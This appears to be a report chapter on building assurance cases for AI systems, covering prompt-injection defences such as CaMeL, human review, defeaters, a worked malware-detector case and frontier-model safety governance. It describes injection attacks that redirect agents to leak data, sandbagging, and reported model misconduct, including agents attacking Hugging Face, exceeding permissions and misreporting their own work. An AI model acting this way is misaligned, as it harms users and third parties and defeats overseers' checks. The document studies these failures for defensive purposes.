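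A very simple guard largely avoids the problem, because it might have no faults. If a program that compares addresses with a list is correct, it stops every address that is not on the list, however confusing the email was. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that the program is free of faults, and that a faulty program would fail every time the model does. The chance of harm is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This calculation requires the engineers' doubts about the program to be unrelated to how often the model fails, but it does not require the guard and the model to fail independently on individual emails. The calculation would not work for a large learned guard, because no one could be 99 per cent sure that such a guard is free of faults.

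### Narrowing the job

Designers can make harmful actions rarer by limiting a system to stated conditions, called its operating domain. For example, a car may be allowed to drive itself only on motorways, where there are normally no pedestrians. This relies on the system being able to tell when it has left the domain, which may require the methods for detecting drift described earlier. It also relies on the domain excluding the dangerous cases, and a motorway can still have a pedestrian on it after a crash.

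Designers can also limit permissions, following an old rule of security engineering that a program should have only the access its task requires. If an email assistant only needs to arrange meetings, they can let it use the calendar and reply to colleagues, but not open the folder of salary records. No wording in an email can then make it send those records. This measure assumes that designers can separate harmful actions from useful ones by type, but some types of action can be either. An assistant that may reply to colleagues can still mislead one into paying a false invoice.

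Critics of guarding object that general-purpose systems have no natural operating domain. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out eight steps for engineering a critical system, and the first five include describing the system's environment, stating what it must do, and identifying the hazards. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot complete these steps, because it does not know how customers will use the model. A company that builds an email assistant around the model can complete them, because it knows who will use the assistant, which files they handle, and what harm a mistaken message could cause.

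This answers the objection for products with a definite job, but not for an assistant meant to do anything a person can do at a computer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. It recommends restricting agents so that, once they have processed untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. A company that wants this guarantee has to make the assistant less general.

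### Separating instructions from data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes protecting an email assistant by dividing its work between two language models, so that it can keep some access to strangers' mail. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives the text of an email. A quarantined model processes the emails but has no tools. If the user wants a summary, the quarantined model writes it, and the privileged model handles only a label such as "summary 1".

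*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a weakness that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who has tampered with the notes cannot add a new step to the task, but he can make the quarantined model return his own address instead of Bob's. The assistant will then send him the document.

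The DeepMind team designed a system called CaMeL to prevent this. It would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program gets the notes, finds Bob's address in them, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires reading the notes, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a particular type of value, such as an email address.
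3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so its tags mark it as untrusted.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy allows documents to go only to trusted recipients and this address is not one of them, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

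Text in the notes can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step. This holds however the attacker words the text, because the interpreter enforces the separation without relying on a model to recognise an attack. David C of the NCSC found that the model itself has no boundary between commands and data, and CaMeL builds one around it.

The guarantee does not ensure that the quarantined model's output is true. An attacker may still make the model write a false summary, and a user may believe it and act on it. CaMeL also cannot plan a task whose steps depend on instructions in an email, such as "do whatever Julia asks in her last message". The company has to refuse such tasks or relax the separation.

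Published assessments of how much guarded designs reduce task completion are fairly favourable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, with "comparable task performance". In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe the reduction as comparatively modest. They tested their own extension of CaMeL with five language models and found that the reduction tended to shrink as the models became more capable. Guarded designs may therefore become more useful as models improve, even if the models themselves do not become robust.

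CaMeL was designed for a single agent, however, and their main finding is that its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. One agent fetched the data, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address.

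The researchers had switched off all security policies to test the separation alone. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email, but a rule that trusts any address in the user's request might not have, because the third agent received the attacker's address in such a request.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the weakness by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. The 0.2 per cent figure may understate the risk, because an attacker who knows about the gap between agents can target it.

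*INFUSE* (2026) reports worse results for defences of agents that type commands into a computer's operating system. Neither a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle nor Progent, which limits an agent's privileges, clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured. The only added defence that measurably improved security changed the model itself. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations of the two systems. The difference from the earlier results may arise because a single operating-system command can do many things, so a rule about commands separates harm from useful work less cleanly than a rule about email recipients.

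### When a person makes the final check

CaMeL prompts the user for a decision when its policy cannot settle a case, and many other systems also rely on a person to catch the remaining errors. This assumes that the person has the time and information to judge each case and is willing to refuse.

Frequent false alarms weaken all of these. Harmful actions are rare, so a guard with the same error rates as the malware detector in the earlier example would flag about ten harmless messages for every harmful one. The user may start approving every flagged message without reading it. Willison warns of this fatigue, noting that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Rare alarms are also a problem, because people who almost never find a mistake tend to stop looking. Researchers call this excessive trust in a machine's output "automation bias".

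A careful reviewer can still misunderstand the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 at Kegworth. A fan blade broke in the left engine, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the 737, in which smoke in the cabin would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down. The left engine then failed and 47 people died. Several instruments had correctly indicated a fault in the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first diagnosis.

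A company can help its reviewers catch harmful requests by asking them a narrow question and showing them evidence that does not come from the model. A user who is asked only "Approve this email?" may quickly say yes, but one who is also told "This file is marked confidential, and nobody at the company has written to this address before" has a reason to pause. The company can also measure how well review works by occasionally inserting a harmful request and counting how many people approve it.

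### Faults in the protections

A correctly built guard can still fail if its requirements are flawed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its software met the safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to flaws in the requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, a guard that perfectly enforces a list of permitted recipients will not protect against a criminal who has taken over the account of someone on the list.

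Protections can also be set up wrongly. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let their models reach real outside systems. Several layers of protection give little extra safety if one wrong setting can disable them all, so engineers need to look for anything the layers share, such as an administrator account or a network connection.

Each new protection also adds hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, whose own failures engineers must then consider. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate a related danger, which safety engineers call a system failure. Every guarded agent in their demonstration worked as designed, but the agents' interactions caused harm.

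The company can find some of these faults by testing the guard while it is running. Every day, it could have the email assistant try to send a harmless test file to a forbidden address, and raise an alarm if the message goes out. It can also make failures easier to undo, for instance by holding every outgoing message for ten minutes. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, because the salary list can't be taken back once it has reached a stranger.

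## Making and judging the case for use while the problems stay open

Guards and limited permissions reduce the harm that a wrong output can do, but someone still has to decide whether to use the system. An assurance case can support that decision even when nobody can show that the model is robust or fully explain its outputs. The people who write the case have to limit the claim to what the evidence covers, state their assumptions and record their remaining doubts. They also name the person who accepts the residual risk and say in advance what would make them withdraw the case.

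### Recording the doubts

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0, and they distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater means that the evidence is too weak to justify the claim. For example, the company may have tested its malware detector only on last year's files. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a harmful program that the detector passed yesterday.

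In the nuclear example, an analyst first claims that a program passed N tests. A critic can object that nearly any program will eventually pass N tests if the failures in between are ignored. The analyst then changes the claim to say that the program passed N tests in a row with no other failures, and checks whether the test report supports it. The objection improves the case, and later reviewers can see from the record that someone dealt with it.

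Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion for a finished case, indefeasibility, allows a doubt to remain without a good answer if the people responsible have examined it and decided that it would not change the conclusion, but it does not allow a credible doubt that nobody has considered. Learned models make this criterion hard to meet because nobody can list every way they might fail. If the writers of a case cannot show that their list of doubts is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby have them add a line for "other doubts" and leave it without evidence, so that readers can see where the argument has a gap.

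### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 add

Assurance 2.0 applies to any system, so it gives engineers no specific help with training data. The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for learned components. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the safety of the whole system, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, engineers produce part of the argument and the evidence for it. For instance, they state what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced before they collect it, then check the data against that statement.

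Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, name AMLAS among several methods that offer reusable argument patterns. Engineers have applied some of these methods to an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, and to the part of Baidu's driving software that predicts where other road users will go. Yu and colleagues found no existing pattern for cars that follow instructions in ordinary language, where a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. They wrote one pattern to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and another to support the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would count as safe but never reach its destination.

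The case for a system called SimLingo uses these patterns. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the case also specifies that the system runs in a simulator and that its sensor is a camera. These limits narrow the claim greatly, and a reader who skipped them might think the case supported driving on a real street.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires engineers to derive the model's safety requirements from those of the vehicle before training, and to keep monitoring the model in the field after release. Nolte and colleagues noted that it lacks guidance on how to trace the connection between the model and the vehicle's safety. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs.

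Engineers can combine AMLAS for the order of work, ISO/PAS 8800 for the link to the vehicle and Assurance 2.0 for checking the reasoning. The three help engineers find which parts of their claim lack evidence, but none provides a method for showing that a model is robust.

### A case for the malware detector

The hypothetical company wants to run a newly trained malware detector on its office computers. Its engineers cannot support the claim that the detector stops malware, so they make a narrower one with two parts, covering 1 January to 31 March 2027:

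- In ordinary traffic, at most one new malware family in 40 will get past the detector and the analysts. (A family is a group of programs built from the same code.)
- An attacker with no copy of the model, 500 submitted files and one week to work will get past them at most one time in seven.

The case assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed for the three months, that the detector quarantines files instead of deleting them, and that an analyst reviews any file an employee wants back. It does not cover servers, or attackers with more time.

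**Drift.** The engineers cannot test the detector on next quarter's malware, so they test the training procedure on past data. They train five copies on files collected up to the end of September, differing only in their random starting values, and run each on 600 families that first reached the company between October and December. The worst copy lets through files from five families. This gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 1.75 per cent on the proportion of families missed, and the engineers claim at most 2 per cent. They count families instead of files because variants of one program are not independent trials.

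Two defeaters remain. The first is that the version going into service has also learned from the October to December files, so it is not one of the five copies tested. The engineers reply that all five performed similarly, which makes a much worse sixth version unlikely but not impossible. The second is that criminals may change their methods faster next quarter than they did last quarter. No test on old files can rule that out, so the engineers rely on monitoring.

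**Evasion.** The company hires skilled testers to play the attacker described in the claim. To support a success rate of at most one in 50, the testers would have to fail in 150 separate week-long attempts. The company can afford 20. All 20 fail, which gives an upper bound of about 14 per cent, or one in seven, a weaker claim than the engineers wanted.

The calculation also assumes that real attackers are no better than the testers. Stronger attackers have broken many published defences, so the possibility that this assumption is false is a serious undercutting defeater. The engineers have no good answer to it and record it as a residual doubt.

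Nobody can say in general why the detector gave a file its score, so the claim in the case is limited to how often analysts err: they wrongly release at most 5 per cent of the malicious files they review. For each file, they get a list of changes that would have reversed the verdict, confirmed by rerunning the detector, and a record of what the file did on an isolated machine. In a trial, analysts review 150 malicious files mixed with harmless ones and release two of the malicious files, which gives an upper bound of 4.2 per cent on the rate of wrongful release.

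According to past records, employees ask for the return of files from about one blocked family in ten. Mistaken releases should therefore let through at most 0.5 per cent of families. Together with the 2 per cent that the detector may miss, that makes 2.5 per cent, or one in 40.

One doubt about this figure is that some malware stays inactive on an isolated machine. Another is that employees mostly request files that look legitimate, and these may be the files that analysts misjudge. The company can reduce the second doubt by repeating the trial with files that employees have requested.

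An executive, not the engineers who wrote the case, should decide whether to accept the risk, and she needs to know what the claim would mean in practice. If 600 new malware families arrive in the next three months, up to 15 of them could reach an employee's computer and the claim would still hold. She would be unwise to sign unless backups and limited permissions can contain an infection. If she signs, the case records her name alongside the doubts she has accepted.

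The case also lists the events that reopen it:

| Event | What it undermines | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Later scans show that the detector missed six of the first 100 new families | The drift claim: at a true rate of 2 per cent, this would happen less than one time in 50 | Sends all unfamiliar files to analysts and retrains the model |
| Anyone finds a trick that repeatedly gets past the detector | The evasion claim | Blocks the trick if it can, and hires testers again |
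| Malware that analysts released turns out to have stayed inactive on the isolated machine | The explanation claim | Requires a second check before any release |
| Someone retrains the model or changes the quarantine | All the test results | Repeats the tests before the new version goes into service |
| 31 March 2027 arrives | The whole claim | Withdraws the case or renews it with new evidence |

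### Numbers for confidence

Each of the three bounds in this case holds at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers could multiply the three figures if the claims were independent, but they often have no good grounds for assuming independence. Bloomfield and Rushby's more cautious rule is to add up the doubts. Three doubts of 5 per cent make 15 per cent, so the engineers can be at least 85 per cent confident that all three bounds hold. The rule soon becomes useless as a case grows. With 20 claims at 95 per cent each, the doubts add up to 100 per cent and the rule guarantees nothing, while multiplication would still give about 36 per cent confidence.

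The figure of 85 per cent allows only for bad luck in sampling, not for the possibility that real attackers are better than the testers. A reviewer could assign that possibility a probability too, perhaps 30 per cent, but she would have little basis for choosing 30 over 10 or 60, and the combined figure would look more precise than her knowledge justifies.

Critics of numerical confidence also object that the methods for calculating it can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, five used a rival theory of evidence, and two used other techniques. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples and found that every method could produce such results.

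Bloomfield and Rushby think their calculation avoids much of this trouble because they first settle whether each step is sound and then combine only simple conjunctions of claims. This addresses how the numbers combine, but not where they come from. For most judgements of evidence, they do not recommend numbers and are content with "low", "medium" and "high". They do see a use for invented figures early in a project, though nobody should quote the result as the probability that the system is safe. If a team assigns 95 per cent to the claims it expects to support well, 5 per cent to those it expects to support badly and 1 per cent to an obvious gap, the calculation shows where more work would make the most difference.

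They also suggest making a weaker claim to gain confidence in it. Engineers who are 90 per cent confident that a system meets one safety level may be 99 per cent confident that it meets the level below, and for some uses that is enough. The malware case is similar, with a claim of one in seven instead of one in 50. That figure comes from counting, and numbers are most defensible in such parts of a case, as long as the case lists the doubts that the count leaves out.

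### Confirmation bias

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Critics of safety cases often cite the inquiry, arguing that a team asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to interpret unclear results in its favour.

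Defenders reply that independent challenge is the remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that capable outside reviewers help, but note that their reviews are usually occasional and come mostly near the end, when changing the design is expensive. They want to build challenge into each step, starting with their test of whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is wrong. For the malware detector, that team would need to find only one trick that reliably gets malware past it.

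Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a team building a countercase in complete isolation may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. They also worry that excessive caution can fill a case with unnecessary evidence and lead reviewers to reject good systems. They had not yet evaluated countercases in practice when they proposed them, so the idea is sensible but not well tested. Independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod project had an independent adviser. A reviewer also needs time, access to the raw evidence and the power to stop the system from going into service.

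### Safety cases for frontier models

The most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, strain these methods further. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate is still at an early stage.

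*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the classical safety case fits AI systems badly. An aircraft's designers specify what it can do, whereas a model's developers discover many of its abilities after training. If a company builds on another company's model, the supplier may change that model, so that the safety case no longer describes the system in use. There may also be no agreed right answers to test against. Developers then often argue instead that the new system is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. This can be reasonable, but in many cases nobody formally assessed the old arrangement.

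Goemans and colleagues published a template for an inability argument whose top claim is that a model cannot give attackers serious help with hacking. The developer describes the ways a model might help, chooses test tasks to represent them, and shows that the model fails at those tasks. The argument requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it depends on the testers getting the model to do its best, which sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) would undermine.

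An inability argument also fails once the model can do the harm in question. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its own framework. For a model at that level, a developer has to argue that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not attempt the harm. Both arguments depend on robustness or on knowing what drives the model's behaviour, so the case again rests on unsolved problems when the potential harm is greatest.

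OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold that month while it gathered more evidence. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

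In September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

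The procedure includes several of the protections already described. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that after the training team writes its case, another person looks for holes in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case, the company is to start a plan for pausing every affected run. Auditors are to have enough access to check the claims in the case.

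These are improvements on a case that nobody challenges. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, so they face the same commercial pressure as the training team. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says he would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, much as airlines learn from near misses. He supports the guidelines, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

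The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by staff or customers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's leaders therefore accept the residual risk, although much of it falls on outsiders, such as the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test in July 2026.

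The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gave an example of reopening a decision. The company reports that staff had begun limited use of a model designed for long tasks and saw failures that its pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

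### The release that OpenAI cancelled

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it reported results on a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

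Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

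A reviewer who had treated Astra's perfect score as evidence about its successor would have been wrong within weeks. The malware case records the same doubt about whether earlier results apply to its retrained detector, and here the doubt was justified. The episode also suggests that a developer will sometimes act on bad results against its own interests, which is some evidence that its tests matter. Outsiders still have little idea how bad a result has to be before the developer acts, because they did not set the standard.

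OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only recently, after cutting the models off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day later, says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to customers. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The company regularly has its own models try to break out of the isolated environments so that engineers can find the gaps.

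The new process is better evidence than a promise, but it does not show that GPT-6.2 no longer has GPT-6.1's faults. To establish that, a reviewer would need both models' results on the same tests of honesty and permission, and some assurance that neither model could recognise the tests.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were proposing an industry-wide rule. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity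 values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the rule.

### Legal duties that precede the methods

The EU's AI Act already contains duties of this kind for high-risk systems, such as a model that assesses loan applicants. Under Article 15, a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its provider must, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use the system properly. Neither article gives a number or a test. The supplier of a loan model can report the model's accuracy under a particular attack, but the supplier cannot tell from the text whether 80 per cent is appropriate, or whether a list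 of Shapley values makes the model sufficiently transparent.

European lawmakers expected technical standards to settle much of this. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has officially listed, authorities presume it complies with the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies fell behind schedule, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

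The delay gives the standards bodies time to agree on tests, documents and definitions. Agreement would at last let buyers compare two suppliers' claims of robustness, but it would not make the models more robust.

These duties probably won't apply to the malware detector. The Act treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The company may still need its assurance case if a customer or an insurer asks for one.

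Developers of frontier models face separate rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under a California law and the AI Act's provisions on the most powerful general-purpose models. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight. Illinois will also require audits from 2028.

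An audit can establish more when the developer's commitments are precise. If a developer has promised to pause a training run whenever a priority alert goes unanswered, an auditor can compare the records of alerts and pauses to check whether it did. If the developer has promised that the model is adequately robust, the auditor first has to decide what "adequately robust" means.
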